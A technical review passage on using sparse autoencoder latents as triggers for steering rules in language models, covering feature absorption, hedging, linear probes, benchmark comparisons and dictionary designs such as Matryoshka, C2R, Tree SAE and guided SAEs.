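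In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks says that a company wanted a model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs, without using regular expressions. The company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. According to Marks, sparse autoencoder latents also did better than linear probes trained on datasets the researchers had assembled, and steering with the latents had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

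Marks calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a real-world problem, if the result holds up. His main doubt is about the probes. He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that the researchers were merely unlucky with their training data, and he suspects that someone skilled at generating artificial examples could train better probes. A commenter on his post asks why the company could not simply detect regular expressions in the output and regenerate those lines. Such a detector would also help researchers study triggers, because it could automatically label every firing and every miss. The system's success shows that its trigger was good enough for this task, but not how often the trigger erred.

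In Chanin and colleagues' letter-editing test, some words changed completely and others not at all, a difference that an average can hide even when the labels are certain. If the latent for the true letter is already inactive, the edit still adds the new letter, so the activation contains both. In the words that did not change, the added letter was evidently too weak to replace the original. Absorption would produce this result, but so would the model storing a word's spelling in some other way.

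The designer of a conditional rule can get the same level of detail by recording, for each test input that contains the concept, whether the rule fired and whether the model's answer changed:

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | Trigger and clamp both work | Clamp is ineffective |
| Rule does not fire | Impossible if the model's output has no randomness | Missed trigger |

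A benchmark score combines the two cells on the right, missed triggers and ineffective clamps. Once the designer has separated them, they can check the missed triggers for weak encoding, splitting, absorption and threshold problems. The ineffective clamps need a different clamp value or target latent.

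## Rules that read several features or a linear probe

When one latent is an unreliable trigger, a designer can keep the dictionary and write a rule that combines several latents or reads a direction in the model's activations directly.

### Firing when any of several latents fires

The simplest combination fires if at least one latent in a chosen set exceeds its own threshold. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs contain a concept that has split between two latents. Latent A fires on 60 of the 100 and latent B on another 35, and each also fires on 20 inputs without the concept:

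| Rule reads | Correct firings | Spurious triggers | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 35% | 64% | 0.45 |
| A or B | 95 | 40 | 95% | 70% | 0.81 |

The two latents' recalls can be added together because the latents fire on different examples of the concept. If they fired independently, the combined recall would be only 74 per cent. Their spurious triggers also add together, unless both latents fire on some of the same wrong inputs.

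F1 is twice the number of correct firings, divided by the number of firings plus the number of concept inputs. Adding a latent therefore raises F1 only if the precision of its new firings is more than half the current F1. For latent B, that precision is 64 per cent, above the required 33 per cent.

Absorbing latents are much less useful additions, because about half of the tokens on which they fired in the letter study by Zhang and colleagues lay outside the letter. Take a latent that fires on 600 of 1,000 concept inputs and on 50 others. If each absorber accounts for 1 per cent of the 400 misses, as was typical in that study, it takes 50 absorbers to recover half of them. The cost depends on how often the absorbers fire on inputs that the main latent already catches:

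| Rule reads | Correct firings | Spurious triggers | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 600 | 50 | 60% | 92% | 0.73 |
| With 50 absorbers, all their correct firings new | 800 | 250 | 80% | 76% | 0.78 |
| With 50 absorbers, half their correct firings new | 800 | 450 | 80% | 64% | 0.71 |

In the last row, each absorber fires on 8 concept inputs and 8 others, but only 4 of those concept inputs are new. The rule then reads 51 latents and has a lower F1 than before. Finding the absorbers also requires labelled examples and usually a linear probe. A designer who has a good probe could use it as the trigger instead.

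Requiring every latent in the set to fire has the opposite effect, removing spurious triggers but lowering recall. This helps when each latent is too broad in a different way. Zhang and colleagues raised the F1 for detecting tench, a fish, in photographs from 0.446 to 0.768 by requiring five ReLU latents to fire together. For one-star reviews, requiring three latents raised the F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590.

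### Weighing several latents

A small classifier gives each latent a weight and fires when the total is positive:

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i f_i(x) > 0$$

where $S$ is the chosen set, $\beta_i$ the weight of latent $i$ and $b$ a constant. Several weak activations can now add up to a firing, and a negative weight lets one latent veto another. Suppose the "coff" latent has an activation of 5 on both "coffee" and "coffin", and a latent for burials has an activation of 4 on "coffin". With weights of 1 and $-1$ and a constant of $-2$, the total is 3 for coffee and $-1$ for the coffin. The same classifier would miss a sentence about coffee at a funeral if both latents were active at those strengths.

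In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used labelled texts to build classifiers that read several latents. They chose the latents whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, then fitted the weights with a penalty that pushes many of them to zero. They used 16 latents for readability and 128 for better performance. Dictionaries with a high L0 gave the best classifiers, and width made little difference. A high L0 often makes single latents imprecise, but a classifier can use the other latents to correct for this.

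Each added latent makes the rule harder to read. A person checking a 16-latent classifier has to consider 16 labels, their weights and how the latents interact, and some of the labels will be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, yet its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". (AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random input with the concept above a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance.)

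Readable latents can show when a rule relies on a flaw in the dataset. A latent that responds mainly to punctuation separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI-written examples in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw without latents, by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

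A classifier built on a few latents can be accurate even if those latents don't represent meaningful concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such classifiers remained accurate even when the researchers froze main parts of the dictionary at random values. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

### Reading a direction in the activation

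A linear probe reads the activation before the dictionary encodes it, so absorption cannot silence it. In the two-concept example, with perpendicular directions $u$ for the parent and $v$ for the child, a probe along the parent's direction computes $x \cdot u$. At full absorption, the parent's latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((u - v) \cdot x)$ instead:

| Input | Parent's latent | Probe |
|---|---|---|
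| Neither concept, $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone, $u$ | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child, $u + v$ | 0 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the probe catches every input with the parent.

The designer does not know $u$ but can estimate it from labelled examples. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on inputs without the parent concept from the average on inputs with it. If a fifth of the inputs with the parent also contain the child, the result is $u + 0.2v$. This includes a small part of the child's direction, but the readings are 1 for the parent alone and 1.2 for both, so the same threshold works.

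Absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction at $u$, so a rule could also read $x \cdot d_1$ and, in this example, repair the trigger without any labels. But real activations contain many other concepts whose directions are not quite perpendicular to $u$. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.036, so 34 unrelated concepts of strength 1 would together shift the reading by about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would then misfire on nearly 1 per cent of inputs, enough to halve the precision for a concept that is present in 1 per cent of them. A trained probe can tilt its direction away from the concepts that interfere most.

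A probe cannot recover information that the model hardly represents, and the model hardly represented the letter for most of the tokens that the broad letter latents missed.

### Detection on AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly detected it. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model under test supplied ordinary responses without it. The test set also included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. Each trained method had 144 training examples per concept, and the test set had about 72.

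| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 |

A latent chosen with labelled examples is only about 0.02 behind the probe.

That small gap could still hide many missed triggers. Consider a latent with perfect precision and recall $r$. When it fires, it ranks the input above every negative, and when it is silent, it ties with them all. Counting a tie as half, its AUC is

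$$r + \frac{1 - r}{2} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

so an AUC of 0.917 would correspond to a recall of only 83 per cent, and 0.695 to 39 per cent. Real latents also fire spuriously, so these figures illustrate the scale and do not estimate recall on the benchmark.

The strong result for word counts suggests that the test is fairly easy. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a trained detector can also exploit differences in their style. Choosing a latent by its label doesn't exploit these differences, so the benchmark may exaggerate how much worse such a latent performs than a trained detector.

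### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues used existing datasets instead, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines, places in Manhattan and ungrammatical sentences. They read the layer 20 activation of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text and trained on up to 1,024 examples. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Their comparison imitates someone choosing a method in practice. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, picked the best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with the latent classifiers included. This time they picked a latent classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC fell slightly.

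The researchers expected latents to help most when training data were poor. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, latents did not improve results in any of these conditions. The test with very few examples matters most for triggers because it weakens the argument that latents are the best choice when labels are scarce.

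Latents also generalized worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not fire on the phrase at all. If the dictionary has a latent for the French phrase, a rule that also read that latent might catch the translation, but the designer would have to anticipate every language.

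These tests use only the last token, whereas a trigger rule normally monitors every token. When the researchers took each latent's maximum over the whole text, latent classifiers beat last-token classifiers on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. Much of this gain came from reading more tokens, since the share fell to 8.7 per cent against a probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

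Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons latents perform worse than supervised methods. If so, part of the gap arises because latents mix concepts, and a classifier that weighs several latents can only partly separate those concepts.

Newer work mostly agrees with the ranking but also finds limits to probes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model of neutrino data, a probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the researchers' validation test for that task. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that probes outperform sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data, but that probes also fail on new combinations of concepts when the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

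*Stop Probing, Start Coding* recommends sparse coding, which replaces the encoder with a search for the sparse combination of decoder directions that best reconstructs each input. This would not fix absorption that the dictionary has already learned. In the two-concept example, the child's decoder direction is $u + v$, so the sparsest exact reconstruction of an input with both concepts activates only the child's latent, not the parent's.

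### Good probes can be poor levers

The ranking changes when the task is to steer the model. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, steering along the linear probe's direction scored 0.098, while steering with latents chosen by label scored 0.165. Difference in means scored 0.239, and prompting the model scored 0.894. A rule can therefore use a probe to decide when to intervene and another method to steer.

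*Steering LLMs?* disputes the low steering score for latents. It matches latents to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tunes the steering strength for each latent separately. It reports that this steers nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. It keeps only the 50 best matches, so a designer who needs a particular concept may not find a latent that works as well. The improvement also depends on labelled data, and it applies only to steering, so the detection results do not change.

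### Gates that read a direction built from latents

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, combine latents with a direct reading of the activation. They choose the 10 latents whose average activation is highest on texts showing a behaviour relative to neutral texts. They add up the decoder directions of these latents and scale the sum to length 1:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} d_i}{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in S} d_i \right\rVert}$$

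During generation, the software computes $x \cdot g$ at each token and does not need to run the dictionary. Every method in the comparison steers by adding the same multiple of $g$ to the activation, and may change at most a share $p$ of the tokens. The methods differ only in which tokens they change.

Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) intervenes on the tokens furthest from the desired behaviour. To reduce toxicity, it fires where $x \cdot g$ is high, much like an ordinary trigger for toxic language, but to induce fear, it fires where $x \cdot g$ is low, because those tokens do not yet express fear. A threshold set on separate texts keeps the share of tokens it fires on close to $p$.

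Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes recent tokens into account. Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the reading at token $t$, measured in standard deviations from its usual value and signed so that higher means closer to the desired behaviour. CLABS computes the shortfall $e_t$ from a target $s^*$ and a running average $\bar{e}_t$ of past shortfalls, then intervenes with probability $p_t$:

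$$e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t, \qquad \bar{e}_t = (1 - \beta)\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

with $p_t$ cut off at 0 and 1. The constant $p_0$ sets the overall rate to the budget. The experiments used $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = \beta = 0.2$. With these values, a single shortfall of 0.5 after a run of zeros adds 0.52 to the probability, while a long run of such shortfalls adds 0.60. The current token therefore still dominates the decision.

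Eshraghi and colleagues tested both gates, CFP and CLABS, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for reducing toxicity and for inducing fear or sadness. At the smallest budgets, both changed the behaviour two to three times as much as random choice or gates based on the model's uncertainty. CLABS had its clearest lead at small budgets, and the gates performed more alike as the budget grew.

The two gates also did less damage to unrelated text. With the toxicity setting and a budget of half the tokens, Gemma's answers to 200 ordinary instructions scored as follows:

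| Tokens steered | Wins against the unsteered answer, judged by GPT-5 mini | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.0 |
| Chosen by CFP | 57.1% | 24.5 |
| Chosen by CLABS | 56.2% | 23.9 |
| Random half | 50.1% | 30.2 |
| All | 43.2% | 41.2 |

These results don't show that the new gates beat a feature-triggered gate at an equal budget, because the other gates in the comparison used the model's uncertainty, the dictionary's reconstruction error or chance. Eshraghi and colleagues did not separately test the trigger that Goyal and colleagues used against toxic language, because they describe CFP as the fixed-budget version of that trigger.

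The two triggers can give different results, however, because CFP reads decoder directions and an ordinary trigger reads the latent's encoder. In the two-concept example, CFP built from the parent's latent would output 1 on an absorbed input, while the latent would output 0. This suggests that CFP should miss fewer absorbed inputs, though confirming this would require comparing both triggers on labelled tokens.

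A fixed budget also suits steering the tone of a text better than blocking a rare subject, because steering can involve many tokens while a rule against a rare subject should rarely fire. If 1 per cent of tokens concern the subject and the gate fires on 10 per cent of all tokens, its precision cannot exceed 10 per cent.

### When latents are still worth using

Latents are most useful when labelled examples are hard to collect, which may explain their reported advantage over probes in the Sieve project. A designer can also find candidate triggers in a dictionary before anyone has defined the concept precisely, and the latents' labels can suggest variants to test.

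Because a dictionary learns without labels, its latents cannot copy labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences to be wrong. On sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did better than both a 128-latent classifier and an ordinary classifier trained on the faulty labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same as theirs, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

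A designer without labels could also use a latent's own firings as provisional labels for a new detector. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 inputs contain the parent alone, 500 contain both parent and child, and the rest contain neither. The absorbed latent labels the 2,000 as positive and wrongly labels the 500 as negative. The difference in means is then

$$u - \frac{500}{8{,}000}(u + v) \approx 0.94u - 0.06v$$

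which reads 0.94 on the parent alone and 0.88 on both. A threshold of 0.5 catches every input with the parent, including the 500 with wrong labels, because they barely affect the average of the 8,000 negatives. A logistic probe trained on the same labels could instead learn the direction $u - v$, which fits them perfectly and reproduces the absorption. The simpler method should therefore be the better choice here, although interference from other concepts could weaken the advantage in a real model.

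## Training dictionaries that absorb less

Reading several latents or a probe works around absorption but leaves the dictionary unchanged. Other methods train the dictionary so that the latent for a general concept (the parent) keeps firing when a more specific concept (the child) is present. They can stop the parent's encoder from subtracting the child's direction, stop the child's decoder from adding the parent's direction, or raise the loss whenever the parent's latent stops firing. Researchers have compared most of these methods by their first-letter absorption scores, but none of the studies below measured the recall and precision of a trigger rule.

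### Tied weights

A tied dictionary uses the same vector to encode and decode each latent, so $w_i = d_i$. Under full absorption, the parent's latent encodes with $u - v$ but decodes with $u$. In a tied dictionary it would also decode with $u - v$, which would add an unwanted $-v$ to the reconstruction when the parent appears alone.

Another latent can cancel this error, but the result is not absorption. In the two-concept example without constants, the tied vectors $u$ and $v$ reconstruct every input exactly, and so do $(u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$. The second pair has these activations:

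| Input | Latent along $u - v$ | Latent along $u + v$ | Total | Total with latents along $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone, $u$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Parent and child, $u + v$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The latent along $u + v$ fires whenever the parent is present, so a rule with a low threshold could still catch every case. The pair containing this latent has a lower sparsity penalty than the correct latents only if the child accompanies the parent more than 41 per cent of the time. In the four-concept toy experiment that share was 20 per cent, so tied training should favour the correct latents there.

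Tying does not prevent hedging, in which a latent mixes in a correlated concept that has no latent of its own. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss of a tied dictionary with one latent for both a parent concept and its child. They let the parent occur alone on 30 per cent of inputs and with the child on 10 per cent, then swapped the two frequencies. In both cases the latent with the lowest loss lay between the two concepts' directions, with or without a sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, it contained about 0.30 units of the child's direction per unit of the parent's in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

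Tying the weights also stops the encoder from changing direction independently of the decoder. An untied encoder can use that freedom to reduce interference from unrelated concepts, as a trained probe does. It is unclear how much this matters in a language model. The seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared do not include a tied dictionary, so the evidence for tying comes from toy models.

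### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in order and reconstructs each input several times, using more of the list each time. Its loss adds up the losses of these nested levels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. Top-K versions leave out the penalty. The first latents must reduce the reconstruction error without the later latents, so training tends to assign them common, general concepts.

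Suppose the inner level contains only the parent's latent and the outer level contains both latents. The inner level of a partly absorbed dictionary then reconstructs the input $u + v$ as $(1 - \delta)u$. The child's latent cannot supply the missing part because the inner reconstruction excludes it. Absorption adds $\delta^2$ to the error but lowers the sparsity penalty by $\lambda\delta$ at each of the two levels, so the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent's latent keeps 90 per cent of its activation on inputs where ordinary training would reduce it to zero.

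The inner level is itself a narrow dictionary, however, and narrow dictionaries hedge. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training trades absorption for hedging. In the example, tilting the parent's latent towards $v$ improves the inner reconstruction of $u + v$ but worsens the reconstruction of $u$ at both levels. If the inner level's loss has weight $\beta$, and each effect is calculated separately, the best values are

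$$\delta = \frac{\lambda (1 + \beta)}{2\beta}, \qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2\beta\, p_{11}}{(1 + \beta)\, p_{10}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the tilt. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent alone on 20 per cent of inputs and both concepts on 5 per cent, this gives:

| Weight of the inner level | Absorption, $\delta$ | Amount of $v$ per unit of $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
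| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting the weights of the levels in Matryoshka dictionaries could make the latents purer, although absorption and hedging both remained. The best weights for a trigger depend on which errors matter more. Hedging mixes a correlated concept into a latent, which can cause spurious triggers when that concept occurs alone, and an absorption score does not count those.

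Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries with L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and the Matryoshka design was best on five of the eight tests, including absorption, especially at an L0 of 40 to 200. Its advantage on tests of how well latents separate concepts grew as the dictionaries got wider, but its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of other designs.

One of the five tests comes closer than the others to measuring a trigger. It uses labelled texts to pick one latent for a concept, then fits a classifier to that latent alone. But the result is an accuracy score, which combines missed and spurious triggers in one number.

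*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries with Matryoshka ones, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionaries had 65,536 latents, with an average of 100 active per token. Over five runs, the absorption score averaged 0.191 for the BatchTopK dictionaries and 0.036 for the Matryoshka ones. The smallest nested level in the Matryoshka dictionaries had 2,048 latents, within the range where the hedging study found far more mixing than in wide dictionaries.

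### Penalising overlap between latents

The method that Jin and colleagues propose, C²R, targets the other half of absorption, the child's decoder. It adds a penalty for pairs of latents that point in similar directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C^2R}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert \right)$$

For each latent $i$ of the $n$ latents, $j(i)$ is the other latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or zero if that is negative. $Z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations on every input in a batch, and $\lVert Z_i \rVert$ is its Euclidean norm.

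An ordinary sparsity penalty treats each input separately, whereas the length of $Z_i$ depends on the whole batch and grows slowly as the same latent fires on more inputs. This can make it cheaper to represent a concept with one latent throughout than to hand some of its inputs to another. In a batch with 2,000 inputs of the parent alone and 500 with both concepts, the penalty for the pair changes as follows:

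| $\delta$ | Sum of the two lengths | $\rho^2$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 70.7 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 0.20 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 76.3 | 0.50 | 38.2 |

The sum of the lengths falls at first and rises only once $\delta$ exceeds a third. Jin and colleagues derive the general condition,

$$\delta \geq \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the sum of the squared parent strengths on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the squared strengths of the child's own direction on inputs with it. They found that 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorbing pairs in trained dictionaries met the condition. The median ratio $A/B$ was about 82, which puts the turning point at a $\delta$ of 0.10.

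The product rises from the start, because $\rho^2$ is zero only when the child's decoder contains none of the parent's direction. In this example, the rise therefore comes mostly from the overlap factor and very little from the batch lengths. The overlap may be much smaller in real dictionaries. The latent that absorbed "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, which gives 0.014 when squared. If absorbers overlap as little with the letter's latent, the penalty would barely affect them. The penalty also compares each latent with only one neighbour, although a letter can have dozens of absorbers.

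Absorption still fell substantially. The table gives the scores Jin and colleagues report for four designs. OrtSAE, one of the alternatives, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of activations.

| Model and layer | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
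| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Jin and colleagues state that C²R has the lowest absorption on both 8-billion-parameter models, but the Matryoshka dictionary has less on Llama. Qwen had almost no absorption to remove. Only the first row is based on several runs, and in that row the 95 per cent intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap.

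The evidence on splitting is weaker. In the same five runs, a BatchTopK dictionary used an average of 28.5 main latents for the 26 letters, and C²R used 27. On Qwen, all four designs used 29.

The argument for C²R over Matryoshka is that it reconstructs activations better. Jin and colleagues test this by replacing the model's activation with the reconstruction and scoring how closely the model's predictions match the original ones, where 1 is a perfect match. At layer 12 of Gemma, Matryoshka scored 0.960, BatchTopK 0.962 and C²R 0.963. At layer 20, Matryoshka and C²R tied. These differences are small, and they matter even less for a trigger rule that adds back the reconstruction error.

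Both designs also scored higher than BatchTopK on a SAEBench intervention test. The test zeroes a few latents to remove an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier meant to detect something else, such as profession. BatchTopK scored 0.035, C²R 0.105 and Matryoshka 0.117. The test is relevant to the second failure that absorption causes, in which zeroing the parent's latent leaves the parent's direction in the child's latent.

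Doubling the weight of C²R's penalty from the recommended value lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 in a single run, but it also lowered the reconstruction score from 0.963 to 0.952 and raised the share of latents that never fire from 0.06 to 0.9 per cent. Jin and colleagues warn that the penalty may suppress separate concepts whose directions are fairly similar. Rare concepts might also benefit less, because their latents have shorter activation lists and so incur a smaller penalty. The researchers found no sign that absorption was worse for rarer letters, but they describe the dictionary they tested only as BatchTopK, so it may not have used the penalty.

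### Letting a child fire only with its parent

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. They arrange latents in layers and assign each one a parent from an earlier layer or a root that is always on. A latent's activation counts only if its parent's is above zero:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent latent is active or is the root} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

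Full absorption is then impossible between a latent and its assigned parent, because the child cannot fire while the parent is inactive. Partial absorption remains possible, since a parent activation of just 0.01 lets the child fire. To discourage it, Cao and colleagues add a loss at each layer on the reconstruction from that layer and all earlier ones, like the nested loss of a Matryoshka dictionary.

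The protection depends on which parent each latent is assigned. "Short" is a word that starts with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size. Its latent can have only one parent, so the other general concepts can still lose inputs to it. Many absorbers also don't fit under a single parent. The "st" latent in the letter study by Zhang and colleagues fired on "RestController" as well as on words starting with S. If its parent were an S latent that fired only on words starting with S, it could no longer fire on "RestController".

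The gate also puts rules keyed to the child at risk. These rules still work under absorption in an ordinary dictionary, but in a tree, the child's latent misses every input that any of its ancestors misses. If a latent has three ancestors that each fire independently on 95 per cent of the inputs it should fire on, its recall cannot exceed 86 per cent.

Pressure to keep the parent active could cause spurious triggers too. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times and dates that also fired weakly whenever another latent responded to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". A rule about dates with a threshold of zero would fire on those political words. The researchers use this case to show that two latents can fire together without being related in meaning. Training could cause the same kind of misfire if it wrongly made the political latent a child of the date latent, because the date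 latent would then have to fire on politics for the political latent to work.

During training, the method periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that account for more of the loss. Halfway through, it attaches any that are still inactive to the root. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead latents as a limitation. In one test, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero, but that test used an extra loss for dead latents at every layer. The main dictionaries used this loss only at the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents unused.

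The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka dictionaries had similar amounts of absorption and splitting, and both had clearly less than Top-K dictionaries. Tree dictionaries also reconstructed activations better than the other two. With about 6,000 latents, tree dictionaries had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka ones, but with about 49,000 the two were roughly equal. Another design, which selects latents one after another, had the best reconstructions but more absorption than Top-K, so good reconstruction does not imply low absorption.

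These absorption results call for some caution because GPT-2 Small has only about 124 million parameters. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) notes that SAEBench warns against relying on its absorption test for models with fewer than 2 billion. Cao and colleagues also did not report a trigger's recall or precision, so it remains unknown whether the gate turns missed triggers into weak spurious ones.

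### Reserving a latent for a labelled concept

All the methods so far leave training to decide which concepts get a latent. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, instead reserve particular latents for concepts that they have labelled. Their guided dictionary, G-SAE, limits activations to between 0 and 1 and adds a second loss for the reserved latents:

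$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left[ y_i \log f_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - f_i) \right]$$

where $C$ is the number of labelled concepts and $y_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. This attaches a direct cost to a missed concept. If absorption reduced a reserved latent's activation from 0.9 to 0.1 on an input that contains its concept, the loss for that label would rise from 0.11 to 2.30. False alarms cost just as much, which neither the nested loss nor the tree's gate ensures.

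Härle and colleagues trained dictionaries with 24,576 latents on Llama 3 8B, using labels for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. They then measured how accurately the best single latent separated texts with and without each concept:

| Concept | Ordinary dictionary | Guided dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Private information, average of 24 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

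For all 26 concepts, the best latent in the guided dictionary was the reserved one. The ordinary dictionary needed an average of 41 latents to match the accuracy of one guided latent. A designer who has labels can therefore get a single trigger without searching for it, and a matching decoder direction for steering, because the latent's position is known in advance.

It's less clear that the gain comes from preventing absorption. These dictionaries keep 2,048 latents active per token, about 20 times as many as those of Jin and colleagues, and absorption is usually rare when so many latents can fire. The ordinary dictionary may have had no single latent for these concepts. Härle and colleagues did not report an absorption score.

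The same accuracy can also come from different rates of misses and false alarms. Chance accuracy in these tests was 0.5, which suggests that half the texts contained the concept. The guided average across the three datasets was 0.86. This could then mean a recall of 86 per cent with false alarms on 14 per cent of texts without the concept, or a recall of 72 per cent with no false alarms. If the concept occurred in 1 per cent of real inputs, precision would be about 6 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

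The labels can also introduce errors. Where a dataset labels only whole passages, Härle and colleagues give every token the passage's label, so training rewards the toxicity latent for firing on "the" in a toxic sentence. They expect such effects to average out over many tokens. Adding a concept later requires more labelled data and further dictionary training, whereas a linear probe needs only the labels. Härle and colleagues compare the guided latent's detection results with those of an ordinary dictionary but not with those of a probe, so they do not show whether the extra training is worthwhile when the latent is used only as a trigger.

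G-SAE improved steering more for private information than for toxicity. Härle and colleagues average a score for how well the output meets the goal with a score for its language quality. G-SAE scored 0.98 for reducing toxicity, against 0.97 for a direction computed from the difference between labelled examples. For private information, the scores were 0.53 and 0.42.

### Running a trigger on a pruned model

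A designer may tune a trigger on the full model, and someone may then deploy a smaller, pruned version of that model. Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero, which changes the dictionary's input activations while the dictionary stays the same.

Gupte and colleagues removed half of the weights in several models and reran SAEBench's tests with the original dictionaries. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are, and SparseGPT tries to minimise the resulting change in each layer's output. The averages over all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B were:

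| Version | Absorption score | Removing an unwanted association | Removing one concept selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.084 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.080 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.083 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

On average, absorption barely changed, while interventions became less effective. Under magnitude pruning, the absorption score rose from 0.067 to 0.076 in the first nine layers and from 0.067 to 0.079 in the next nine. Since the average was stable, the score must have fallen from 0.121 to about 0.083 in the last eight. Gupte and colleagues say magnitude pruning did the most damage on every measure, but its average absorption score is lower than SparseGPT's.

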